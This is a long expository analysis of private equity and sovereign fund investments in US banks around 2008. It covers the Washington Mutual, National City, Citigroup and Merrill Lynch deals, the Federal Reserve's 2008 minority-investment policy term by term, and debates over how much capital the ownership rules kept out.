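TPG gave Washington Mutual the money before receiving most of its voting rights. It bought only about $7 million of common shares and put the rest into nonvoting preferred shares, which would convert to common shares once existing shareholders had agreed and the antitrust waiting period had ended. A firm can therefore raise capital at once even when the votes need approval, but the terms penalized Washington Mutual for delay. If the preferred shares had not converted by the end of June 2008, they would earn dividends of 14 percent a year, rising in steps to 17 percent. Without shareholder approval, the conversion price would also fall by 50 cents every six months, up to a total of $2.

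Two weeks later, National City, a bank holding company in Cleveland, raised $7 billion in much the same way. It sold shares at $5, 40 percent below the market price, according to CFO. Corsair Capital, a private equity firm that specializes in finance, led the deal. Corsair and one other private equity investor supplied $985 million, according to LawFuel's *Law Firm Cravaths Represents Goldman Sachs As Adviser To National City Corp*. Corsair also received warrants, and its vice chairman joined National City's board. *National City Takeunder Financing, Steeper Than Steep (NCC)* (McIntyre, 2008) puts Corsair's stake at 9.9 percent, just under the threshold for approval.

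Both investments lost money within six months. Regulators closed Washington Mutual's main bank on September 25, 2008, the holding company went bankrupt, and TPG and its co-investors lost nearly everything they had put in. In October, the bank holding company PNC (2008) announced it would buy National City for $2.23 a share. At that price, the shares the two private equity investors had bought for $985 million were worth about $440 million. PNC also agreed to pay $384 million to certain warrant holders. The two investors therefore lost between roughly $160 million and $550 million, depending on how much of that payment they received.

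A board seat did not save either investment, but this is weak evidence about the value of control, because both banks had made their bad loans before the new directors arrived and even a majority owner could not have undone them.

### Gains and losses at Citigroup and Merrill Lynch

GIC and Kuwait made money on Citigroup although its share price collapsed. In February 2009, as part of an effort with the US government to strengthen its capital, Citigroup offered to exchange their preferred shares for common shares at $3.25 each. GIC's original conversion price was $26.35, so the new price gave it about 2.1 billion shares instead of 261 million (GIC, 2009). After the exchange in September, GIC sold about half of its stake at a profit of $1.6 billion (Reuters, *GIC trims Citi stake to below 5 pct; reaps $1.6 billion*). Kuwait sold its whole stake that December for $4.1 billion, a return of 37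 percent (Goma, *Kuwait sells Citi stake, makes $1.1 billion profit*). Someone who had bought common shares in mid-January 2008 would have lost more than 80 percent by then.

Abu Dhabi had to convert at $31.83 a share or more, so it would get at most about 236 million shares for its $7.5 billion. Citigroup's shares traded at $3.44 when Abu Dhabi took legal action in December 2009, according to The National's *ADIA takes action over Citigroup investment*. At that price, 236 million shares would have been worth about $810 million. The 11 percent payment brought in $825 million a year until conversion, far too little to make up the difference.

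Abu Dhabi accused Citigroup of fraud, among other things, and asked arbitrators to cancel the investment or award it more than $4 billion. One complaint was that Citigroup had diluted Abu Dhabi's stake by issuing preferred shares to other investors. The arbitrators unanimously rejected every claim in October 2011, according to Citigroup's law firm, Paul, Weiss.

Abu Dhabi then asked a federal court to set the decision aside, but Daniels (2013), in *Abu Dhabi Investment Authority v. Citigroup, Inc*, refused. His opinion describes how hard it was for the fund to find out what Citigroup had known. Weeks before the investment, a Citigroup manager had emailed senior executives about "significant but possibly unrecognized financial losses". Citigroup produced more than 550,000 pages of documents, but the arbitrators turned down a request for all documents on those losses. They also refused to order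 the release of bank examiners' reports, partly because the request came late and partly because regulators would not waive confidentiality. A director would normally have had access to such reports, while a passive investor had to rely on what the bank chose or was required to disclose.

Abu Dhabi began a second arbitration in 2013 and lost again in December 2016, though one arbitrator sided with it. Raymond (2017) reported in *Abu Dhabi fund loses crisis-related arbitration against Citigroup* that the majority found the contract clause at issue imposed no continuing duty on Citigroup to make commercially reasonable decisions. Abu Dhabi had given up any role in Citigroup's governance, and its contract did not make up for that.

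Temasek had better protection. If Merrill Lynch sold shares for less than $48 within a year, it had to pay Temasek the difference on each share Temasek had bought. In July 2008, Merrill Lynch had to sell shares far below that price, and it agreed to pay Temasek $2.5 billion, more than half of Temasek's original $4.4 billion investment. Temasek had to spend all of it on the new shares, with no further protection. Calculated Risk's *on merrill stock dilution plan* (2008), a post on a finance blog, described the result as "dilution without additional capital", because Merrill Lynch issued the shares and got its own money back. Even so, Reuters put Temasek's combined losses on Barclays and on Bank of America, which had taken over Merrill Lynch, at more than $4 billion.

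### What capital without control cost the firms

Citigroup, Merrill Lynch and Morgan Stanley had promised to pay about $2.7 billion a year, or nearly 9 percent, on the $31.6 billion of convertible securities they sold in these private deals. Part of this replaced the dividends that common shareholders would have received. Citigroup also gave private buyers better terms than the public. In the same month, it sold the public convertible preferred shares that paid 6.5 percent and had a conversion price of $33.73, according to Emirates 24/7. GIC and the other private buyers got 7 percent and a lower conversion price, but they supplied a much larger sum.

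Price discounts also widened. Temasek paid about 13 percent below the market price in December, TPG 33 percent below in April and Corsair 40 percent below two weeks later. The TPG figure exaggerates the change, because Washington Mutual's shares had jumped 29 percent the day before the announcement on reports of the deal. TPG's discount was about 14 percent relative to the price before that jump.

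The lack of control probably did not cause these discounts. Washington Mutual's other investors got no board rights but paid the same $8.75 as TPG, which got a director and an observer. If investors had wanted a discount mainly because they lacked influence, TPG should have paid more. Instead it also received most of the warrants. TPG may have earned its better terms by committing first and drawing in the others, but the identical price fits better with fear of further loan losses than with concern about influence.

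### Whether the losses deterred later investors

The first losses did not drive the funds away. Some months after its January purchases, Kuwait's fund was still considering larger stakes in Citigroup and Merrill Lynch, according to Gulf News' *Kuwait plans big Citi, Merrill buys*. Temasek sought antitrust clearance for a larger stake in Merrill Lynch when the shares had halved, which also suggests continued interest. Temasek's $2.5 billion reinvestment in July is weaker evidence, because the contract required it.

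Confidence seems to have faded later. Temasek sold out around the start of 2009, in what Reuters called "hasty exits". Reuters' *Kuwait sells Citi stake, makes $1.1bn* (2009) reported both the Kuwaiti fund's profit and criticism from members of parliament over its US bank investments. But banks' losses were also growing quickly, so even a fund with no bad experience would have had good reason to stay away.

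The effect of the ownership rules is especially hard to isolate because the Federal Reserve relaxed its approach to minority investors on September 22, 2008, three days before Washington Mutual failed. Private equity firms considering a larger minority stake that autumn had just seen TPG and its partners lose almost $2 billion on their minority stake in Washington Mutual.

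## The Federal Reserve's September 2008 policy statement, term by term

On September 21, 2008, the Federal Reserve approved Morgan Stanley's application to become a bank holding company, which brought the firm's investors under the bank control test. The next day, the Fed relaxed its reading of the third part of that test, controlling influence. Its new policy statement covered minority investors, defined as companies with 10 to 24.9 percent of a bank's votes. They could now have a director and, if they kept their votes low, a larger share of the equity. The statement hardly changed the limits on their contracts and business with the bank, or the duties of a company that took control.

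The Federal Reserve could relax only its own interpretation of the law. According to Mayer Brown's *Federal Reserve Board Policy Statement On Equity Investments In Banks* (2008), a law firm's note to clients, it had no power to change the Act's threshold of 25 percent of any class of voting shares. The statement also did not change the requirements of the Change in Bank Control Act, so an investor that raised its stake from 9.9 to 20 percent of the votes under the new policy generally still had to notify a regulator. Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *Federal Reserve Issues Policy Statement Liberalizing the Restrictions on Minority Investments* (2008) explains that the policy technically did not apply to savings associations such as Washington Mutual, which had a different regulator.

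### The 1982 statement

The Federal Reserve wrote the earlier policy in 1982 to address a different problem. Federal law at the time generally stopped a bank holding company from buying a bank in another state. Some holding companies expected Congress to lift the ban and bought large nonvoting stakes in out-of-state banks. According to the Federal Reserve's *Board Interpretations of Regulation Y*, their contracts often included an agreement to merge once the law allowed it. Some contracts also required the bank to get the investor's approval before it entered a new line of business, or made a takeover by anyone else impossible or too expensive.

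The Federal Reserve concluded that these investors were using contracts to get rights that normally come with votes. It accepted nonvoting stakes of moderate size but wanted management to stay free to run the bank. It suggested that the bank have a right to buy the investment back, so that it could escape a burdensome contract, much as a borrower can by repaying a loan early. It wanted an investor selling its rights to voting shares to offer them to the bank first and otherwise spread them widely among the public. Deals involving rights to less than 25 percent of the votes were much more likely to pass.

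The Federal Reserve took the 25 percent guideline from the Act's threshold and applied it to votes that an investor might later transfer. It expected the guideline to limit nonvoting stakes as well. Over time, the guideline became a cap on all equity, including shares that would never carry a vote, according to a memo by another law firm, Simpson Thacher's *Federal Reserve Policy Statement on Equity Investments in Banks* (2008). The firm thought it odd that voting and nonvoting shares then counted equally. By 2008, a private equity fund with no merger plans faced a limit that the Federal Reserve had designed for banks planning to merge.

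The 1982 policy also asked bank holding companies to submit nonvoting equity investments for review before making them final, while the Federal Reserve could still ask for changes to the terms. The Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas passed this request on to banks in a circular, *Statement of Policy on Nonvoting Equity Investments by Bank Holding Companies* (1982).

### One director, or two beside a controlling company

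Before 2008, the Federal Reserve generally refused a board seat to a company with 10 to 24.9 percent of a bank's votes. The main exception was for an investor with less than 15 percent when someone else held a larger block, but Simpson Thacher says that in practice this did not extend to banks with publicly traded shares. Most minority investors therefore stayed just below 10 percent so that they could have a director. Corsair's investment in National City fits this pattern. Its stake was reportedly 9.9 percent, and Corsair's vice chairman got a board seat.

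Under the new policy, a minority investor with any stake below 25 percent could generally have one director. The Federal Reserve reasoned that bank boards typically have nine or ten members, so an investor with one director would find it difficult to control the bank without other sources of influence. It also accepted observers, who attend board meetings and can give advice but have no vote. A fund with 24.9 percent of a bank could therefore have both a director and an observer, as TPG had negotiated at Washington Mutual. This was probably the most useful change for a fund that wanted a say in how the bank was run, because it no longer had to choose between a board seat and a large block of votes.

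An investor could have two directors if it met three further conditions:

- its share of the board was in proportion to its stake, measured by votes or by total equity, whichever was larger;
- its directors made up no more than 25 percent of the board;
- another shareholder was a bank holding company that controlled the bank.

The Federal Reserve rounded an investor's proportional share of board seats to the nearest whole number. An investor with 15 percent of the votes, and no larger share of the equity, could have two directors on a board of ten (1.5 rounded up) but only one on a board of nine (1.35 rounded down).

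The third condition, that the bank also have a controlling company as a shareholder, mattered most. The Federal Reserve saw that company as a strong counterweight to the minority investor because it had already approved the company, supervised it and could expect it to support the bank. But few banks had such a shareholder. Willkie Farr & Gallagher thought the condition "severely limits" the usefulness of the second seat, and Simpson Thacher expected the seat to help mainly at subsidiaries and closely held companies. A controlling family did not satisfy the condition, because the Act covers only companies. Mayer Brown was more enthusiastic and gave the example of an investor with 33 percent of a bank's equity and two directors, though that investor would still have needed a controlling company beside it.

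The minority investor's directors could not chair the board or any of its committees. They could sit on a committee if they held no more than a quarter of its seats and could not make or block its decisions by themselves.

### Up to one-third of the equity

The Federal Reserve still believed that an owner of 25 percent or more of a bank's total equity would in most circumstances have a controlling influence, even if many of its shares had no vote. But it reasoned that an investor with few votes was less likely to have one. The Federal Reserve therefore decided that it would not expect an investor to have a controlling influence if its stake stayed within three limits:

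- less than one-third of the bank's total equity;
- less than 15 percent of any class of voting shares;
- less than one-third of any class of voting shares, if all the investor's convertible shares were to convert.

The 25 percent cap still applied to investors with 15 percent or more of the votes. The Federal Reserve did not explain why it chose 15 percent or one-third.

Suppose a bank has 100 million voting shares worth $10 each and no other equity. An investor holds 14.9 million of them and wants to buy new nonvoting shares at the same price. If the investor buys *n* million, it will own 14.9 + *n* million of the bank's 100 + *n* million shares. Under the old cap, (14.9 + *n*) / (100 + *n*) has to stay below 0.25, which allows about 13.5 million new shares. If the cap is one-third instead, the investor can buy about 27.6 million.

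| | 25 percent cap | One-third cap |
|---|---|---|
| Voting shares held | 14.9 million | 14.9 million |
| New nonvoting shares | 13.5 million | 27.6 million |
| Value of the whole stake | $284 million | $425 million |
| New money for the bank | $135 million | $276 million |
| Share of the votes | 14.9 percent | 14.9 percent |

The investor's total stake grows by half, but the new money for the bank roughly doubles. If the investor bought its voting shares from other shareholders, the bank received nothing for them.

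An investor that preferred votes could instead hold 24.9 million voting shares and almost no nonvoting shares, for about $250 million. To invest $425 million, it had to give up ten percentage points of the votes. The 15 percent limit also introduced a sudden drop in the amount an investor could hold. If the investor in the example bought another 100,000 voting shares, it would have 15 percent of the votes, and the most it could invest without raising a control question would fall from about $425 million to $283 million. The Federal Reserve might have overlooked such a small excess in practice, but no investor could have counted on that.

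The example assumes that the shares sell for exactly their value in the bank's accounts, which matters because the Federal Reserve measured total equity partly from those accounts. According to Simpson Thacher, the Federal Reserve divided the cost of the investment by the sum of that cost and the bank's accounting equity. If the bank has $1 billion of accounting equity, an investor who starts with no shares and buys all its shares from the bank can invest up to $333 million under the 25 percent cap and $500 million under the one-third cap.

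Now suppose the accounts show $2 billion, but the bank's 100 million shares still sell for $10. The one-third cap then allows an investment of $1 billion, which would give the investor half of the bank's shares. If the new nonvoting shares were convertible, the third limit would prevent this, because it depends on the number of shares, not their accounting value. The investor could buy at most about 50 million shares, for $500 million. For nonvoting shares that never convert, the cap was therefore loosest at banks whose shares sold for much less than their accounting value, and such banks were likely to need capital.

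An investor could not easily get around the cap by lending, because the Federal Reserve also counted convertible debt as equity, along with any significant amount of subordinated debt, which is repaid after a bank's other debts.

### Convertible shares and their resale

A large block of nonvoting shares is usually hard to sell, so investors often wanted nonvoting shares that could later convert into voting ones. The Federal Reserve had long counted such shares as voting shares from the start if the holder could choose to convert them or if they converted automatically after some time, and it kept this position in 2008. If Merrill Lynch had been a bank holding company in January 2008, the mandatory convertible shares it sold to Korea and Kuwait would have counted as voting shares more than two years before they carried voting rights.

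The Federal Reserve took a milder view of shares that could not convert while the original investor held them. The investor could transfer these shares only in the following ways:

- to one of its own affiliates, or back to the bank;
- in a widespread public offering;
- in sales that gave no buyer, or group of connected buyers, 2 percent or more of any class of voting shares;
- to a buyer that would control more than half of the votes without them.

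Willkie Farr & Gallagher says these terms confirmed earlier guidance. But they were more valuable than before because they now applied to stakes of up to one-third of the equity.

The terms let an investor sell its shares but kept it from passing a large block of votes to a buyer the Federal Reserve had not approved. The Federal Reserve had argued in 1982 that an investor able to choose who gets a large block of votes has power over the bank, even if it cannot cast those votes. If the investor in the worked example sold all 27.6 million nonvoting shares at once in private sales, it would need at least 11 unconnected buyers. It could not sell them as one block to a company that wanted influence over the bank, unless that company was getting a majority anyway. An investor therefore had to expect to sell at close to the ordinary market price, without a premium for influence.

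### Freedom to argue with management

Before 2008, large minority investors in banks usually made passivity commitments, which are written promises not to use a stake to direct the bank. According to Simpson Thacher, the standard version had an investor promise not to try to influence dividends, lending decisions, the prices of services, personnel or even the opening hours of branches. An investor could hardly complain about the business without coming close to breaking one of these promises.

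The new policy allowed a minority investor to talk to management like any other shareholder. The investor could argue for a different dividend, a new share issue, the sale of a subsidiary, a merger, or new managers. The Federal Reserve accepted that these were attempts to influence the bank, but held that discussions alone were not the kind of influence the Act was meant to cover. The final decision had to remain with the shareholders as a group, the board or the managers.

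The investor could not back its arguments with explicit or implied threats to sell its shares or start a proxy fight, which is a campaign to collect other shareholders' votes against management. It could still vote its own shares as it liked, including in a proxy fight that someone else had started.

Implied threats to sell shares are hard to define. A bank's managers already know that a sale by a large, unhappy shareholder would look bad to the market, so an investor with 15 percent of the votes hardly needs to mention selling. The ban on such threats may have prevented open confrontation without removing much of the pressure on managers.

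The law firm Willkie Farr & Gallagher found the guidance partly contradictory. An investor could advocate changes, yet the Federal Reserve also wrote that the investor's role in decisions "must be limited to" voting its shares and voting as a director. US securities law generally requires an investor with more than 5 percent of a class of a public company's shares to publish its plans for the company, and the law firm wondered whether disclosing those plans honestly could itself go beyond the communication the guidance allowed. Investors that make money by pressing companies to change had the most reason to worry.

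### Passivity commitments before and after

Two cases show how the promises changed. The Federal Reserve's *Order Approving the Acquisition of Shares of a Bank* (2007) allowed Bank of Nova Scotia to buy 10 percent of First BanCorp in Puerto Rico. Investment Executive reported that the buyer promised, among other things, not to have a director at First BanCorp or try to influence its dividend policy.

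Morgan Stanley made a different set of promises in June 2009 so it could keep a stake of up to 9.9 percent in Herald National Bank, a new bank in New York. The Federal Reserve's *Order Approving Retention of Shares of a Bank* (2009) lists all twelve. Morgan Stanley could have one director, and none of the promises specifically prohibited it from arguing about dividends or lending. But it promised not to exercise a controlling influence, make its employees officers of the bank, run candidates against the board's nominees, or threaten to sell its shares to get its way. It also promised not to solicit other shareholders' votes, except in connection with its own director.

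Morgan Stanley also promised to stay below 25 percent of Herald's total equity, although it held less than 15 percent of the votes and might have qualified for the one-third cap. It may not have wanted a larger stake. Both investors were regulated banking groups, so the comparison shows how the standard wording changed but not how strictly the Federal Reserve would have treated a private equity fund.

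The promises were legally enforceable because the Federal Reserve made its approval of Morgan Stanley's stake conditional on them and could bring proceedings if Morgan Stanley broke them. It also warned all minority investors that it would consider how much influence they actually used, as well as the wording of their contracts. An investor could therefore stay within every numerical limit and still acquire control through its later behavior.

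### Business with the bank

The Federal Reserve had traditionally prohibited a minority investor from doing any material business with its bank, because of the influence that such business can bring. Over the years it had often allowed small dealings, especially when the investor's share of the votes was closer to 10 percent than to 25. The 2008 statement kept this approach. The Federal Reserve would look at each case, paying particular attention to four things:

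- how large the business was;
- whether it was on market terms;
- whether the bank remained free to deal with others;
- whether the bank could end the arrangement without a penalty.

The last two concern the source of the influence, because a bank has little reason to fear losing a supplier it can easily replace.

The limits could be tight. Morgan Stanley, with total assets of about $626 billion, could keep no more than $500,000 on deposit at Herald, less than half a percent of Herald's $114.7 million in deposits. The two could also sell each other shares in loans, but only on market terms and only up to 5 percent of Herald's total lending in each direction.

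For a private equity fund that wanted only a financial return, such limits probably added little work beyond checking for forbidden dealings. They mattered much more to an investor that wanted a stake because it hoped to do business with the bank. That investor could not have fully solved the problem by accepting fewer votes, because the Federal Reserve treated business ties as a separate sign of influence.

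### Covenants

A covenant is a promise in a contract to do something or to refrain from it. Investors with few votes often ask for covenants that require their consent before the company makes a major decision. The Federal Reserve had objected to this since 1982 and continued to do so. It was concerned about any covenant that restricted the bank's decisions on:

- hiring, firing or paying its top managers;
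- entering new lines of business or changing its operations substantially;
- raising more debt or equity;
- merging with another firm, or buying one;
- selling important subsidiaries or assets.

To protect its shares, an investor could still stop the bank from issuing securities that ranked ahead of them, changing their terms, or liquidating. It could also have limited rights to financial information and consultation.

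Some contracts partly protect an investor's claim and partly direct the business. Temasek's price guarantee at Merrill Lynch, for example, did not forbid new share sales but made them much more expensive. The Federal Reserve objected to terms that "otherwise inhibit" a bank's ability to raise capital, but did not say whether such a guarantee would count.

A second rule gave banks their own reason to refuse strict covenants. Shares count towards a bank's required capital only if their terms are consistent with safe banking. If a covenant unduly restricted management, particularly in a crisis, regulators might not count the investor's money as capital.

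The ban on these covenants made the new board seat more important. An investor with a fifth of an ordinary company's shares might rely on a veto over new debt or a change of chief executive, but in a bank it could only argue its case and cast one board vote in ten. Whether this was enough would depend on how much the investor trusted the existing managers, and many investors had reason to distrust them after a year of heavy losses.

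### Source of strength

Under the statement, a company that took control of a bank still had to be ready to support it. Simpson Thacher thought this duty would be an "insurmountable obstacle" to control for most private equity funds if it meant an open-ended promise of more money. The same problem had ended Blackstone's purchase of Alliance Data a few months earlier. The Federal Reserve had made owning 24.9 percent of a bank more attractive but left the burden of owning 25 percent unchanged. If anything, the gap between the two had widened, because an investor just below the line now had a director and more freedom to speak, and would take on the duty by crossing it.

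### What remained uncertain

The limits were guidance, and the Federal Reserve still decided each case on its facts. In an early test in October 2008, the Federal Reserve (2009) let Mitsubishi UFJ Financial Group (MUFG), Japan's largest bank, buy up to 24.9 percent of Morgan Stanley's voting shares. It allowed MUFG one director and an observer, and skipped public notice because of the emergency. In June 2011 it let MUFG have a second director, according to The Japan Times' *Fed clears MUFG's Morgan stake* (2011), although no other company controlled Morgan Stanley. The Federal Reserve could evidently be more generous than its guideline. But the Federal Reserve already supervised MUFG's US banks, so a private equity fund could not assume the same treatment.

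The Federal Reserve's 2020 control rule turned much of this guidance into numerical presumptions and left in effect the parts of the earlier policy statements it did not replace. The rule applied the one-third equity cap regardless of the investor's voting share and set percentage limits for business ties. It included no presumption of control for threats to sell shares, and it ended the routine use of standard passivity commitments.

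The 2008 statement left open how to treat several investors that bought into the same bank together. Suppose three funds each bought 20 percent of a bank's votes, so that each was below the threshold but together they had 60 percent. If the Federal Reserve regarded them as a single association under the Bank Holding Company Act, it could attribute the combined stake to each fund, and all three would have to accept the duties of control. A regulator could also find that they were acting in concert under the Change in Bank Control Act. In a footnote, the Federal Reserve acknowledged that simultaneous investments often raise both questions, but said that the statement did not address them.

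The statement did not mention silo structures, in which a manager takes control of a bank through a separate fund. A manager considering one still did not know whether the Federal Reserve would treat its other funds as connected to that fund.

These omissions reduced the value of the changes for the largest deals. A single minority investor can help a bank that needs some extra capital, but a bank that has lost most of its capital may need new owners for nearly all of its shares. If no investor is willing to take control, several have to invest at once. WilmerHale's *Federal Reserve Issues Guidance on Noncontrolling Investments in Banking Organizations* reported that the new policy was expected to bring in capital. Sullivan & Cromwell, another law firm, was more cautious. *Noncontrolling Investments in Banking Organizations* (2008), a post on the DealLawyers.com blog, reported that week that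 the firm considered group investments and silo funds "arguably more important" than the issues the Federal Reserve had addressed.

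## How much private capital the ownership rules kept out

Nobody has measured how much private capital the ownership rules kept out of US banks. The law stopped diversified private equity funds, which had plenty of money to spend, from taking control of banks. But many banks were unwilling to sell shares at the prices investors would pay, and the two largest private investments of autumn 2008 came from companies that were not private equity funds.

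### The claim that the law blocked a large pool of money

By May 2009, private equity funds had more than $400 billion in unspent commitments from investors. Subramanian (2009), in *A White Paper on the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation’s Proposed Statement*, takes this estimate from The Wall Street Journal. In his view, regulation was holding up a "natural marriage" between this money and the troubled banks. CapGen, a private equity firm that invests in banks, paid him to write the paper.

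Coates and Scharfstein had made a similar argument in a draft of February 2009. It was difficult to borrow to buy companies or to sell them on the stock market, so the funds had few other good uses for their cash, and many would lose the right to call on it over the next several years. Coates and Scharfstein added that a recovery in bank lending would help the funds' other investments. This point is weaker, because a fund that rescued a bank would bear the whole risk but share that benefit with every other borrower.

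They asked the Federal Reserve to presume control at 10 percent of the votes instead of 5. But the statute had no presumption of control at 5 percent, and according to Simpson Thacher, the Federal Reserve's own presumption of a controlling influence began at 10 percent for investors in public companies and for the largest shareholder in any bank. The proposal would have spared investors below 10 percent some negotiation, but many of them, like Corsair at National City, were already close to the proposed limit.

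The sums involved were also modest. At the end of January 2009, the four largest bank holding companies were worth $238 billion. If one investor in each had raised its stake from 5 to 10 percent at that point, the companies would have received about $12 billion. The government had put $90 billion into the same four companies.

Coates and Scharfstein also wanted clear rules on when regulators would treat several investors as a single group. Such rules could have brought in much more capital, because five unconnected funds with 10 percent each could have supplied half of a bank's equity.

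### Debt overhang

Coates and Scharfstein blamed the shortage of new equity mainly on the banks' existing shareholders. Suppose a bank owes its creditors $100 million, and its assets are equally likely to turn out to be worth $120 million or $90 million. The shareholders get $20 million in the good case and nothing in the bad case, when the creditors lose $10 million. The shares are therefore worth $10 million today and the debt $95 million.

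The bank now sells $10 million of new shares and keeps the money in cash. This is what happens to the value of each claim:

| Claim | Before the sale | After the sale |
|---|---|---|
| Creditors | $95 million | $100 million |
| New shareholders | None | $10 million |
| Existing shareholders | $10 million | $5 million |

After the sale, the bank can pay its creditors in full even in the bad case, so their claim is worth $5 million more. All the shares are worth $15 million, which is half of the $30 million left over in the good case. New investors will not pay $10 million for less than $10 million of shares, so they take two-thirds of the company. The existing shareholders' stake loses half its value, so they would vote against the sale even though it makes the bank safer.

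This example involves no ownership rule, so relaxing one would not remove the problem. But giving the new investor control might help if it could run the bank better. If better management added $5 million to the value of the shares, the existing shareholders would keep their $10 million and have no reason to object. An ownership rule that keeps out such an investor, or denies it influence, makes debt overhang harder to overcome. The effect should be strongest at badly managed banks and weak at banks whose main problem is bad loans that no owner could improve.

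### Doubtful assets and the hope of a bailout

Investors also did not know what the banks' assets were worth. Citigroup's accounts showed equity of $126 billion at the end of September 2008, when the stock market valued the company at $112 billion. Four months later its market value was $21 billion. An investor that trusted the September accounts would have seen a bargain, but few investors trusted them. Coates and Scharfstein note that a buyer of new shares could not be sure the bank would be solvent even after the sale. Selling new shares also sends a bad signal, since managers who thought their shares were undervalued would prefer not to sell any.

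The prospect of a government rescue gave banks another reason to wait. If the shareholders in the example expect the government to supply the $10 million on easier terms, they should refuse the private offer. Coates and Scharfstein thought this did more economic harm than the dividends and large bonuses that troubled banks kept paying.

European banks provide some evidence that US ownership rules were not the main obstacle. In 2008, European firms raised more than $100 billion through rights offerings, in which a company offers new shares to its existing shareholders at a set price. Royal Bank of Scotland raised $24 billion this way and UBS raised $16 billion. A US bank holding company could have done the same without bringing any investor near a control threshold, because shareholders who take up their rights keep the same percentage of the company. US regulators could also have required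 banks to raise capital. In 1993 they ordered Glendale Federal, a large savings association, to do so by fixed deadlines, and it sold the shares.

Coates and Scharfstein probably overstated the banks' reluctance. They wrote that US bank holding companies had issued no substantial amount of equity since the crisis began, but US banking organizations had raised about $100 billion of capital by April 2008. Not all of that was common equity, but the banks were clearly willing to raise capital in some form. The claim fits the period after the summer of 2008 better, when share prices were much lower and a rescue looked more likely.

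### What lawyers expected from the September 2008 statement

Law firms disagreed about how much the Federal Reserve's new policy would achieve. Willkie Farr & Gallagher thought it might "open the door" to more private equity investment in troubled banks. Cleary Gottlieb's *Federal Reserve Relaxes Restrictions on Non-Controlling Investments* (2008) described some added flexibility and clarity. A note on the legal website JD Supra called the change modest and left open whether it would bring in significant new money. Simpson Thacher expected no fundamental change for private equity, but thought the Federal Reserve's willingness to revise positions it had held for 25 years might lead to further changes.

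Some lawyers soon concluded that the statement had not been enough. An article on Mondaq, another legal website, complained that much private capital was still on the sidelines because an investor had to choose between staying passive and becoming a holding company. Its authors wanted Congress to:

- presume control from one-third of the votes instead of 10 percent;
- make control automatic at 50 percent instead of 25;
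- give new holding companies five years instead of two to bring their other businesses into line with the law;
- limit or end the source-of-strength duty.

These proposals went much further than those of Coates and Scharfstein. The lawyers argued that the duty had rarely produced capital that would not have come anyway, and that fund managers could not make an open-ended promise because they had obligations to their own investors. If that is right, a higher voting threshold would help only by letting funds buy more shares without taking on the duty. Lawyers who arrange such investments have an interest in looser rules, but Blackstone's failed purchase of Alliance Data supports their view of the duty.

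Regulators' attitudes may have deterred investors too. In an interview for Bank Director's *A Missed Opportunity for Private Equity*, Castle Creek's John Eggemeyer described the Federal Reserve as "deathly afraid of private equity investors." He believed it feared they would get around its supervision and gain more control than the rules allowed. A fund that expected such suspicion might stay away even if its plan met every published limit. But Eggemeyer's own firm had accepted the Federal Reserve's supervision and kept investing in banks.

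### Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley

Two very large private investments followed the Federal Reserve's statement within weeks. Both went to investment banks that had become bank holding companies the day before the statement came out.

On September 23, 2008, Warren Buffett's Berkshire Hathaway agreed to buy $5 billion of preferred shares in Goldman Sachs. The shares paid a 10 percent annual dividend and came with warrants to buy $5 billion of common shares at $115 each. That was about 43 million shares, or roughly a tenth of the company. Berkshire took no board seat. A deal like this could probably have gone ahead under the old policy, since it kept Berkshire's potential votes low and its nonvoting stake far below a quarter of Goldman's equity. Goldman also sold about $5 billion of common shares that week in a public offering, where buyers of small blocks have no reason to think about control.

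Mitsubishi UFJ (MUFG) agreed to invest $9 billion in Morgan Stanley for about 21 percent of the votes, including shares it could get by conversion. This deal made more use of the new policy because it gave MUFG a board seat. But the two firms had announced plans for a stake of up to 20 percent on the same day as the policy statement, so they had been negotiating before its terms were public. MUFG also wanted a long-term business partner, so its decision is poor evidence about private equity funds.

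Even with an emergency approval, Morgan Stanley had to accept worse terms from MUFG after a short wait. In late September, MUFG planned to buy $3 billion of common shares at $25.25 each and $6 billion of convertible preferred shares. Morgan Stanley's share price fell below $10 before the deal closed on October 13. MUFG still invested $9 billion, but it took only preferred shares, which ranked ahead of common shares and paid 10 percent a year. With a normal review of up to three months, Morgan Stanley might have lost the deal.

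Together, the two investors supplied $14 billion in three weeks. So well-known firms could still raise private capital at the worst point of the crisis, but it cost 10 percent a year, compared with 7 to 9 percent in the private deals of January 2008.

### The growth of private equity investment after 2008

*Private Equity Investment in U.S. Banks* (DeYoung, Kowalik and Torna, 2018) reports that private equity investment in US banking companies rose from about $400 million in 2008 to more than $7 billion in 2012. Both figures need careful interpretation before the rise is treated as strong evidence for the new policy.

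The $7 billion appears to be the total that funds had invested in banks by 2012. The study covers 88 investments between 2004 and 2016 that averaged $74 million, or about $6.5 billion in total, so the funds could not have invested $7 billion in one year.

The $400 million figure for 2008 must leave out some large deals, since TPG's investment in Washington Mutual was five times that amount. The study covered bank holding companies and may have excluded Washington Mutual because it was a savings association. If the figure covers year-end holdings, it would also omit Corsair's investment in National City, which PNC had bought by then. Either way, the growth starts from an unusually low point, just after private equity had lost most of its largest investments in the sector.

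Banks' need for capital grew over the same period. According to Subramanian, the FDIC's list of problem banks grew from 90 institutions at the end of March 2008 to 305 a year later. Irani (2018) linked this growth to the arrival of private equity in slides that comment on the study and share its title. He also compared the 2012 peak with total bank equity of about $1.5 trillion. On those figures, private equity had supplied less than half a percent of the industry's capital four years after the Federal Reserve relaxed its policy.

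Half of the investments were for less than $23 million, and the banks that received them had average assets of $4.1 billion, compared with $37.5 billion at other publicly traded banks. Irani suggested three reasons why funds chose small banks: larger banks could sell shares to the public, bidding at FDIC auctions was too competitive, and the Washington Mutual loss had scared investors. The ownership rules are a plausible fourth reason. One fund can add substantially to a small bank's capital by buying a fifth of the bank, but a very large bank needs several funds at once and so faces the uncertainty about when investors count as a group.

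The size of the stakes suggests that the new policy did have some effect and that many funds used the greater freedom it gave them. The median stake was 13.6 percent and the median number of directors was one, a combination that the Federal Reserve had generally refused before September 2008. The comparison is rough because some of these stakes may have included nonvoting shares.

Other funds took control of banks. In 2010, CapGen bought 45 percent of Palmetto Bancshares for $55 million, and Ford Financial Fund invested $500 million in Pacific Capital Bancorp and ended up with 98 percent. CapGen was a specialist that had registered as a bank holding company, and Subramanian says the 2008 changes generally made no difference to such firms.

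### Private equity's share of all new bank capital

Private equity has a larger role in broader counts. French and colleagues cite a November 2012 American Banker article that found $31 billion had "changed hands" in 187 private equity deals involving US banks since the start of 2008. They compare this with $392 billion of capital injections into insured banks from 2008 to 2013. The Treasury invested about $245 billion through its bank programs, which leaves at least $147 billion from private sources.

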